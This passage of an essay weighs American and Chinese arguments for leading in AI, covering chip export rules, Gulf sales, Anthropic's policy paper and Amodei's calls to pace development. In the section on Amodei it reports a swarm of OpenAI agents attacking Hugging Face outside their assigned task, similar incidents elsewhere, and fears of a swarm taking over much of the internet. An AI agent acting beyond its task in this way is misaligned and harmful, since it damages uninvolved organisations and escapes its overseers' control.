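The rule protects American customers from delays, but not customers in Kenya or Brazil. It also has no human rights condition, which someone worried about Chinese surveillance would probably have wanted. But it excludes companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist that includes several Chinese makers of surveillance equipment, so it keeps the chips from some of the buyers most involved in repression.

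On the whole, these conditions fit partiality better than the superiority claim. But an official who believes that everyone would gain from an American lead could also have written them. He might think that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and so prolongs the lead. Representative Rich McCormick made part of that argument when he said that the sales would let America remain "the standard". Pottinger could hold the same belief about an American lead and oppose the sales because he thinks they would shorten it. Whether an official supports the sales therefore can't show which claim he holds.

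#### Who decided, and under what pressure

Different parts of the US government took different positions here. On the day of Trump's announcement, his Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Amo quotes the department's warning that the smugglers had threatened national security. The two positions are compatible, since licensing lets the government choose the buyers, which smuggling prevents. But there was also resistance in Congress, where a House committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill to restrict such exports (Roll Call, 2026).

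In November 2026 the administration moved the other way and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to the official announcement it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A listener who accuses "Washington" of changing its reasons may therefore be comparing statements from two officials who never agreed.

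Leaders also work under constraints. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks. If he is right, the H200 decision shows what Trump was willing to trade, which may not be what he thought best for Americans or anyone else.

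Even the size of the concession is hard to judge. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports a House committee's disclosure that officials approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had requested. Roughly 31 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. But none of the approved chips had arrived by May, and in July Kessler said there had been very few shipments. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them.

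#### A licence for Brazil

The November rule affects some of the outsiders whose interests the superiority claim is supposed to include. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale.

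A Brazilian company may need Washington's permission to buy a chip that an American company in São Paulo can buy without it. One possible impartial reason is that American courts can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules. Still, someone who says that an American lead is good for Brazilians should be able to explain why Brazilians must accept this arrangement and what they get for it. Brazilians have little formal say in the rule, which took effect before the Commerce Department's 60-day public comment period was over.

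### Selling chips to the Gulf monarchies

In May 2025 Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and announced large AI deals with both, including a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed two companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips or their equivalent. It attached security and reporting requirements and said the sales would promote American leadership in AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that if America refused to sell to the Gulf states, they would turn to China.

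The deals make sense from the standpoint of national partiality, because the buyers are rich, friendly to the United States and willing to invest there. The deals are harder to reconcile with the argument that democracies must lead because autocracies will use AI for repression, since Freedom House rates both countries "Not Free".

Sacks's argument could bridge the gap. If the Saudi government would get comparable chips from China anyway, American sales may leave Saudi dissidents no worse off, and could leave them better off if America attached conditions that China would not. But that depends on whether China could supply comparable chips, and on whether the conditions would protect dissidents and not only keep the chips from China. A Chinese official could also use the argument to defend selling surveillance equipment to any dictator who might otherwise buy it from an American company.

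Anthropic faces a similar question. In its paper, it criticises China for selling repressive technology to autocrats, but asks the US government to promote American AI around the world, with no exception for autocracies friendly to Washington. Anthropic expects the best American systems to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. That may be true of a model that refuses certain requests, but a chip will run whatever software its owner chooses.

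### China's offers and China's conduct

Chinese companies have given away many capable models that anyone in Nairobi can download, and the Chinese government has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Both seem to belong in the right-hand column of the table, since they share benefits and give outsiders a say.

Free models benefit Kenyans, whatever the motive for releasing them. Releasing them is also a sensible strategy for companies that are behind, because users who won't pay for the second-best model may take it for free. A better test would be whether a Chinese company that had the best model gave it away. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Anthropic competes with them, so a listener should check this claim against their latest releases. If the claim is right, anyone who wanted a Chinese lead because of the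 free models should now be less confident.

China's own export controls are less generous. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have required foreign companies to get its permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce. Those rules resemble the American one that now affects Brazil, so a Chinese official who objects to the American rule should be ready to explain China's. He might say that China was responding to American controls, but that is an argument from self-defence and would not show that a Chinese lead is better for third countries.

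China's treatment of the H200 is more revealing. Chinese companies badly wanted advanced chips, and the AI company DeepSeek had said that lacking them was its biggest problem in competing with American rivals. Yet in January customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the government was letting in limited numbers by August. In November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing was evidently willing to slow its own AI companies to make the country less dependent on American technology. This is strong evidence that Beijing values self-reliance, but it doesn't show how much Beijing values the interests of Kenyans.

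### What costly commitments show

Any government can say that it wants AI to benefit humanity, so a listener learns very little from the statement. A listener learns more when the government commits to giving something up for that goal, because a government that didn't mean it would be less likely to do so.

Some invented numbers show how much such a commitment can tell. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a government gives foreigners' interests serious weight. It would accept binding limits on its spying on foreigners with probability 0.30 if it gives their interests serious weight, and 0.05 if it doesn't. If it accepts them, the chance rises to

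0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86

If a government doesn't accept such limits, the chance that it is well-meaning falls only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42 percent, because even well-meaning governments seldom accept them. Failing to accept limits is therefore much weaker evidence than accepting them.

A loss is evidence of a party's motives only if that party chose to bear it. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for its chips. The government imposed any loss that does result, so it is not evidence of Nvidia's concern for the world. Anthropic chose to refuse the Pentagon's terms and lost defence work, which is better evidence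 that it meant its limits on surveillance of Americans than anything it has published.

It also matters who benefits from a sacrifice. A government may give up a lot to keep chips from a rival, but if its own people benefit, the sacrifice is as consistent with national partiality as with the claim that its values are superior. To tell the two apart, a listener needs a case where the country makes a sacrifice and foreigners benefit.

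*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that, according to what the US Treasury secretary told CNBC, Trump and Xi agreed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. People everywhere would gain if both countries kept to this. But neither gave up a weapon or agreed to let anyone check, so for now the agreement is little more than a declaration. If both governments let inspectors from third countries examine how their armies use AI, they would lose some secrecy but give much better evidence that they meant it.

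## The steps applied to American arguments

Americans make roughly three kinds of argument for a US lead in AI. Some officials speak openly of national advantage. Others say that democracies must lead, and some people, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, add that a lead would give American companies time to make AI safe. The arguments overlap, and Amodei uses all three.

### Open national advantage

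On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States in AI. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. A few days later President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

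Without "us", Bessent's argument is roughly this:

- If China gets far enough ahead in AI, the United States will be unable to defend itself.
- The American government should prevent that.
- Building data centres quickly will help to prevent it.
- Therefore Americans should accept more data centres.

Bessent's argument rests on self-defence and a government's duty to its own people. He made no claim about what is good for Kenyans and didn't need to, since a government may protect its own people first. The weak point is that "far enough" ahead is vague, and Trump's "wins" is vaguer still. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said in September 2025 that the United States needed a "metric for winning". The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan suggests using exports, since Anthropic quotes its focus on "promoting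 the export of the American AI technology stack". But a country could sell AI to most of the world without being able to overpower anyone, so good export figures wouldn't show that America had escaped the danger Bessent described.

The best impartial version of the argument starts from the same fear. If the leader in AI could defeat any army, a large Chinese lead would put Kenyans and Danes at Beijing's mercy too, and only the United States could prevent it. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to hope that America doesn't fall far behind.

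However, the same premise makes a large American lead just as dangerous to anyone who can't trust Washington. The more decisive a speaker says winning would be, the more evidence outsiders need about the winner. South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" in June 2026. These labels claim that America is superior but are not evidence that it is.

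Trump's remark doesn't name a country, so it needs no rewriting for the test of changing the country. Xi Jinping could say the same words, and they would give him the same reason to race. The remark may also make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two states. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the states are that there is anything to win. Remarks like Trump's and Bessent's imply the largest possible gain for the winner, which leaves the fewest cases where an agreement makes sense.

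As a hypothetical example, suppose an agreement is worth 50 to each of two states, and a state that breaks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and otherwise gets nothing. If winning is worth 80, breaking the agreement is worth 48 on average, so both states do better by keeping it. If winning is worth 1,000, breaking it is worth 600 on average, so each state has an incentive to break it. A government will behave the same way if it wrongly believes that winning is worth 1,000.

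American officials don't always act as if they believed in it. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" but added that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards. His claim about Beijing's motive is more useful than the one about the day after tomorrow, because later events could count against it. If China stayed just as interested in talks when the gap narrowed, or lost interest when it widened, Bessent should be less sure that the lead is why Beijing wants to talk.

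### Democracies must lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the greatest danger was a tight race to superintelligence, in which democratic and authoritarian countries would both abandon caution. He thought that only a "healthy lead of democratic allies" would leave a margin for error, and that only American leadership could realistically produce a system to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as treaties have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

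Aschenbrenner appeals to survival at least as much as to democracy, and people outside America, such as Kenyans, want to survive too. But within two sentences he went from a lead by democratic allies to leadership by America, and he assumed that the leader would use its lead to be careful. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to become a serious competitor once it "wakes up to AGI". Two years later, Kyle Chan still told Congress that AGI was not Beijing's goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow", which means accepting models a year or two behind America's while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, since he gave no date in that sentence, but an undated prediction is hard to count as evidence either way.

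Appeals to "the free world" often group the United States with countries whose interests can differ from its own. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the incoming administration could secure a historic advantage "for the U.S. and the free world". An advantage for the United States may or may not benefit other countries in that group, such as Denmark.

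Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the most developed argument of this kind. It can be written as six premises and a conclusion. The middle column shows whose interests each one concerns.

| Premise | Whose interests | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The political system in which people build the best AI will shape the rules for it everywhere | Humanity | Anthropic asserts this |
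| The Chinese Communist Party would use leading AI to repress people at home and help autocrats abroad | Humanity, including Chinese people | Anthropic cites Xinjiang and past exports |
| Its army and hackers would become more dangerous | The United States and other democracies | Anthropic gives examples and imagines others |
| A close race would make companies and governments careless | Humanity | Anthropic gives a plausible mechanism and figures on Chinese safety practice |
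| Tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | None directly, since this concerns the means | Anthropic argues this at greatest length |
| America and its allies would use the lead to protect rights and safety | Humanity | Anthropic mostly assumes this |
| **Conclusion:** the United States should tighten chip controls, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models and promote American AI abroad | | |

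The conclusion depends mostly on the superiority claim. The premise about armies and hackers could support a plain argument from self-defence, but Anthropic presents the lead as part of its mission to help humanity through the arrival of powerful AI. Where the paper sets out its policy aims, Anthropic writes that a lead would protect "the national security interests of the US and other democracies" and get those states "favorable terms" from authoritarian ones. In the next paragraph, it turns to "risks to humanity". Terms that favour democracies may also be good for people elsewhere, but Anthropic doesn't argue that they would be.

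Anthropic's best argument is that a dictatorship with powerful AI might never fall. Dictators have always needed many police officers and soldiers to watch, arrest and shoot people, and they sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could do much of that work. People everywhere therefore have a reason to want such AI to appear first in countries where voters can remove the government. The argument doesn't assume that Americans are better people than the Chinese, and it applies especially strongly to the Chinese people themselves.

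The argument also applies to the United States, because an American president who could replace reluctant officers with obedient machines would be harder to restrain. It therefore supports strict limits on any government's use of AI at least as strongly as it supports one government's lead. The paper's proposals concern China and exports, and none would limit an American president's use of AI.

A second difficulty is that in Anthropic's bad scenario, the gap between American and Chinese models is similar to the one that existed when the paper was published. The introduction warns that Chinese companies might catch up with America and "even" overtake it, and calls the result an "authoritarian triumph". But in the bad scenario, the second of the two the paper describes in detail, Chinese models are still a few months behind and slightly less capable. Anthropic estimated in the same paper that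 American models were then "at least several months" ahead. A warning about a dictatorship getting the most powerful AI first doesn't automatically apply to one that gets it a few months later. Anthropic has other reasons to fear a narrow gap, such as rushed safety work, but these need their own evidence.

For a Kenyan, the two scenarios are also less one-sided than Anthropic makes them out to be. In the second, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer countries and offer cheap models that still work well. Anthropic counts this as influence for Beijing, which it would be, but a clinic in Kisumu would also get cheap AI. In the first, Chinese companies hardly compete outside a few autocracies, so the clinic would have fewer sellers to choose from. But in the second scenario, Chinese military hackers also get into vital systems in most countries, which might well matter more to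 the clinic than the price of its software. Judging which scenario is better for Kenyans requires weighing these effects, which Anthropic doesn't try to do.

#### How the lead was used in June

An advocate of democratic leadership should be able to say what Danes and Japanese people would get from it. In June 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the order as the latest turn in a public dispute between the company and the government. It also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

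The order treated citizens of allied democracies the same as citizens of rival states. One order doesn't show how America would behave over decades, and an official may have had a good reason that he couldn't publish. But the order is the kind of evidence relevant to the last premise in the table, and it counts against that premise. It also shows that Anthropic can't promise foreigners the benefits of an American lead, because the government can overrule the company.

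Anthropic has also made an openly partial argument. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". His example was a policy that lost the company customers. Anthropic refuses to sell to any business, anywhere, whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region. Anthropic may believe both that it owes America special loyalty and that America's lead is best for the world. If so, a foreign reader of *2028* can fairly ask which belief it would follow when the two conflict.

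### A lead that buys time

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

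Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that in the second step democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because China would get ahead if they slowed down more.

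On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for an American law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

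Unlike the invented senator, Amodei wants American companies to use their lead to slow down. This is the best of the American arguments from an impartial point of view. It builds on Anthropic's earlier point that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. Everyone suffers if people lose control of AI, so people in Kenya have a reason to want the more careful country to stay ahead and go slowly. The reason doesn't depend on that country being America, so a careful Danish lead would serve as well.

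People who don't run AI companies make similar arguments. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead to gain time and a stronger negotiating position, though they aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger chip controls would help America if it ever wanted a treaty with China.

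#### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But he now says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his rule, the present lead would allow a delay of 6 to 12 months. To get two years, the United States would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

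The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are compatible if chip controls delay China more than safety work delays American companies, but the whole plan then depends on the controls.

The rule also assumes that China would keep its speed if America slowed down. It might not, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that agreement among American companies alone might therefore slow the frontier and preserve their lead, while admitting that this is speculation. If *L* is the lead in months, *d* the American delay, and *s* the share of that delay that spreads to China, the lead that remains is

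*L* − *d*(1 − *s*)

Suppose America's lead is 9 months and American companies take an extra 12 months. If none of that delay spreads to China, China ends up 3 months ahead, but if half of it does, America stays 3 months ahead. Nobody has measured *s*, the share of the delay that spreads. But Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese laboratories stay close largely by copying American models, which implies that *s* is well above zero. If that is right, Amodei's limit on slowing is probably too strict.

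Anthropic's actions so far hardly test the limit. The company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and bars new frontier models from work on their successors for 14 days. Neither measure ends America's lead, since OpenAI and Google can carry on. The most important rival for a company deciding alone is in California, and Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

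#### What the argument takes for granted

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and gives two reasons, which Bauschard quotes. The first is that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The second is that if those projects avoid losing control of their AI, China will be able to dominate democracies militarily.

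The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to every AI company, and says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. If American companies were carefully preventing the danger, there would be much less need to slow them down. They might still be more careful than Chinese companies, but the published comparisons mostly measure protection against misuse, which is a different problem.

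The second reason fails the test of changing the country, because an American company may also lose control of its AI, and if it doesn't, America will be able to dominate others militarily. Amodei therefore needs the superiority claim, that America would be more careful or would use its power better, but the military half of the argument contains no evidence for it.

Bauschard's main complaint is that Amodei's view of the Chinese threat is "more asserted than demonstrated". He adds that Amodei expects AI to escape human control in his writing on safety, but to obey the Chinese state in his writing on China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei explicitly says that China would be dangerous in either case. Bauschard has a stronger point when he asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American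 companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before it was too late. On that view, widening the lead to buy time could start a war.

Other critics think Amodei gives away too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. This view is stronger than it may seem. If a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes, America should slow down by much less than its own lead, because nobody knows exactly how large that lead is. Anthropic itself calls estimates of the gap "necessarily uncertain". A government that thought it was nine months ahead when it was really four could spend six months on safety and fall behind.

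How serious this is depends on the size of the lead, which informed people disagree about. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and that safety rules are too small a burden to matter by comparison. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. If a 90-day wait stopped all work, three new models a year would mean 270 days of delay, or about nine months. But the wait would only keep each new model from helping to build the next one, and other research could continue, so the actual delay should be much shorter.

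The preprint on races raises a different doubt. It describes a situation called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the state behind sprints to catch up. The New Indian Express says Amodei's essay fits this situation. In the model, the situation ends when the state behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing. A model with four parameters can't predict what the Chinese government would do, but it suggests that Amodei has neglected the easier remedy. Chinese officials who had read a full account of the Hugging Face attack might want to slow down for their own reasons.

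#### Would he pause if China did?

Amodei gives three reasons not to stop AI development: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined, and suspects that he would oppose one even then. Amodei's first essay did, however, include a full pause as the highest of four levels of possible cooperation with China.

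The question is worth asking of any speaker who gives China as a reason. If Amodei would welcome a pause that included China, then his conclusion depends on fear of China, and he should try hard to find out whether the Chinese government would agree. If he would oppose it anyway, his conclusion depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely. Those reasons have nothing to do with which country leads, so hearing more about China would not change the minds of Americans who disagree with him about them, such as Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI.

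People outside both countries also have a complaint about even the careful version of the argument. They would bear the danger if the leader made a mistake, but Amodei's second step gives them no say unless they live in a democracy with a frontier AI company, which in practice mostly means the United States. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would be slow to set up, but an advocate who says the lead is for everyone's safety should eventually want something like it, and could begin by giving evaluators from Brazil or Kenya the access that Amodei offers to American ones.

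### Who profits from talk of a race

The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that told him "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many such cases. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Executives at Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

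This is good evidence that the companies had a motive to talk about a race, but weaker evidence that the talk won them the money, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. Zuckerberg also used the idea of a race to resist regulation, while Anthropic uses it to ask for tighter controls on chips. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that anyone could get something done by attaching the word "China" to it. If she's right, a listener learns little from the mere mention of China in a proposal.

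Anthropic's critics see the same motive in its calls for caution. The Daily Wire accuses the company of using export controls to justify rules that would entrench its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He is willing to assume Amodei's worry is genuine, but he doesn't think an AI company's chief executive should decide how fast the industry goes.

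Speakers with a stake in the argument can be right, as loyal ones can, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, so its criticism of Amodei, if anything, goes against its own interest. Human rights groups have documented the camps in Xinjiang independently of AI companies. By contrast, the claim that American laboratories are carefully preventing disaster comes mostly from the laboratories themselves, which is one good reason to want outside evaluators to have access to them.

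A law that slows every company could benefit the leading one, so Anthropic's support for such a law is only weak evidence of its motives. Its six-week delay is better evidence because its competitors haven't promised to wait. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. If it did so while OpenAI and Google pulled ahead, it would be much harder to call his argument a sales pitch.

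## The steps applied to Chinese arguments

Chinese officials seldom say that the world needs a Chinese lead in AI. They more often say that AI will make China stronger, or that no country should dominate the technology. Some Chinese philosophers have described a better world order, and at least one Western writer has made an impartial case for a Chinese lead.

### Development and rejuvenation

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners mentioned humanity's sustainable development, China's national competitiveness and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" in a single sentence. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition.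 In 2025 he told the Politburo to face up to China's weaknesses and become self-reliant, and added that AI could be a public good for the whole world.

Without "our", the main argument is roughly this:

- AI will make Chinese people richer and the Chinese state stronger.
- A government should make its people richer and restore their country to its former standing.
- Therefore the Chinese government should make China a leader in AI.

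This is a partiality claim, and the part about prosperity is easy to defend. Chinese people are on average much poorer than Americans and about four times as numerous, so their gains matter a good deal even to someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight.

"Rejuvenation" refers to China's recovery from the century after the First Opium War, when foreign powers repeatedly invaded it and took territory. Hurka's view that people may favour those with whom they have suffered evil fits this history well. The history explains why Chinese people might look after one another, but it doesn't explain why China should rank first. Mongolia, Turkey and Britain also once ranked higher than they do now, and they can't all regain their former positions.

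Chinese leaders also count unification with Taiwan as part of rejuvenation, but national partiality doesn't justify using an AI lead to force it. If the Taiwanese are compatriots, as Beijing holds, partiality gives extra weight to their interests, including their interest in choosing who governs them, and polls in Taiwan have long shown little support for unification soon. If they are foreigners, partiality doesn't permit China to conquer them.

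### Benefits for everyone

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and it opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The government released an action plan at the same conference, with proposals for open-source AI and help for poorer countries.

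Xi made further offers in September 2026 at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, he said China would lead the effort to set up an open-source AI community for the group. He also called on poorer countries to help build "a community with a shared future for humanity", his usual phrase for the world order he wants.

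In these proposals, the officials claim that *American* dominance would be bad, which is different from claiming that a Chinese lead would be good. If no country should monopolise AI, China shouldn't either. Taken at their word, they are arguing for something like the shared development in the invented welfare figures, which had the highest total for the world. A Kenyan can accept that argument without wanting China to lead.

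Chinese commentators come closer to a superiority claim. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?*, a July 2026 editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, discusses a *New York Times* comparison in which Americans treat AI like nuclear weapons and the Chinese treat it more like nuclear energy, which countries can share and sell. The editorial traces the difference to "fundamentally different ways of thinking". ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates a similar essay by the editors of the Chinese journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, who contrast Silicon Valley capital with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach.

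The contrast is partly true, but it is based on what the two countries do now, when China is mostly behind. The rare-earth rules suggest that Beijing is less willing to share where it has the advantage.

An official who argues that countries should join China's organisation because nobody should have a monopoly must assume that the organisation would restrain China too. A listener could ask whether it might publish a finding against a Chinese company, or whether Beijing would support it as strongly if its headquarters were in Brasília.

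Under the 2023 initiative, AI suppliers should also respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. This protects governments from foreign interference, which many have good reason to fear. But it would not protect a Kenyan journalist if her own government bought Chinese AI to track her.

### Tianxia and humane authority

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued since 2005 for a world order based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an idea he takes from the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago. He thinks international politics fails because each state looks at the world from its own point of view. A tianxia order would start from the world's point of view and treat no people as outsiders.

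This is an impartial ideal, and Zhao says the new order would not belong to any one country. His standard for a good change is very demanding. In what he calls a "Confucian improvement", one party can gain only if the others gain as well. The invented welfare figures show what follows from it:

| Change between invented outcomes | Americans | Chinese people | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a US lead to a Chinese lead | −7 | +6 | −1 |
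| From a US lead to shared development | −4 | +4 | +1 |
| From a Chinese lead to shared development | +3 | −2 | +2 |

Everyone is better off in all three outcomes than with no AI, but moving from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off, so no such move is a Confucian improvement. Zhao's standard therefore gives no reason to prefer a Chinese lead to an American one. It doesn't even favour shared development, unless the winners compensate the losers.

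The historian Ge Zhaoguang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, objects that the tianxia of Chinese history was a hierarchy, often held together by force, that put the Chinese centre above the "barbarians" around it. The British-based political scientist William Callahan asked in 2008 whether Zhao's system would end hegemony or replace a Western one with a Chinese one. Zhao can fairly answer that he is proposing an ideal, and that Americans still appeal to the equality in their Declaration of Independence, though slaveholders signed it. But an ideal is not evidence of how a government will behave, in China or America. Someone who uses tianxia to support a Chinese AI lead still has to show that Beijing would act on that ideal.

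Yan Xuetong, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks more directly what makes a good leader. Drawing on the ancient philosopher Xunzi, he distinguishes *humane authority*, which attracts followers by moral example, from hegemony, which depends on power but keeps its commitments to allies, and from tyranny, which relies on force. These descriptions are general, and any country might or might not fit them. In a 2011 *New York Times* article, Yan wrote that China would have to reduce corruption and the gap between rich and poor to offer a model that foreigners would admire.

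That makes his theory easier to test than most claims of national superiority. If China had humane authority, many countries would presumably follow it willingly, and the polls discussed earlier are mixed for both China and the United States. However, the headline on Yan's article was "How China Can Defeat America", and he treats morality partly as a means of winning a contest for power. A government that took this view might behave well only while it needed followers, and a decisive AI lead could remove that need.

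Victoria Hui, a political scientist who studies ancient China, also warns against inferring China's conduct from Confucian texts, because Chinese states fought and expanded much as European ones did. The same warning applies to Americans who infer their country's foreign policy from its constitution.

### Who said "Cold War playbook"?

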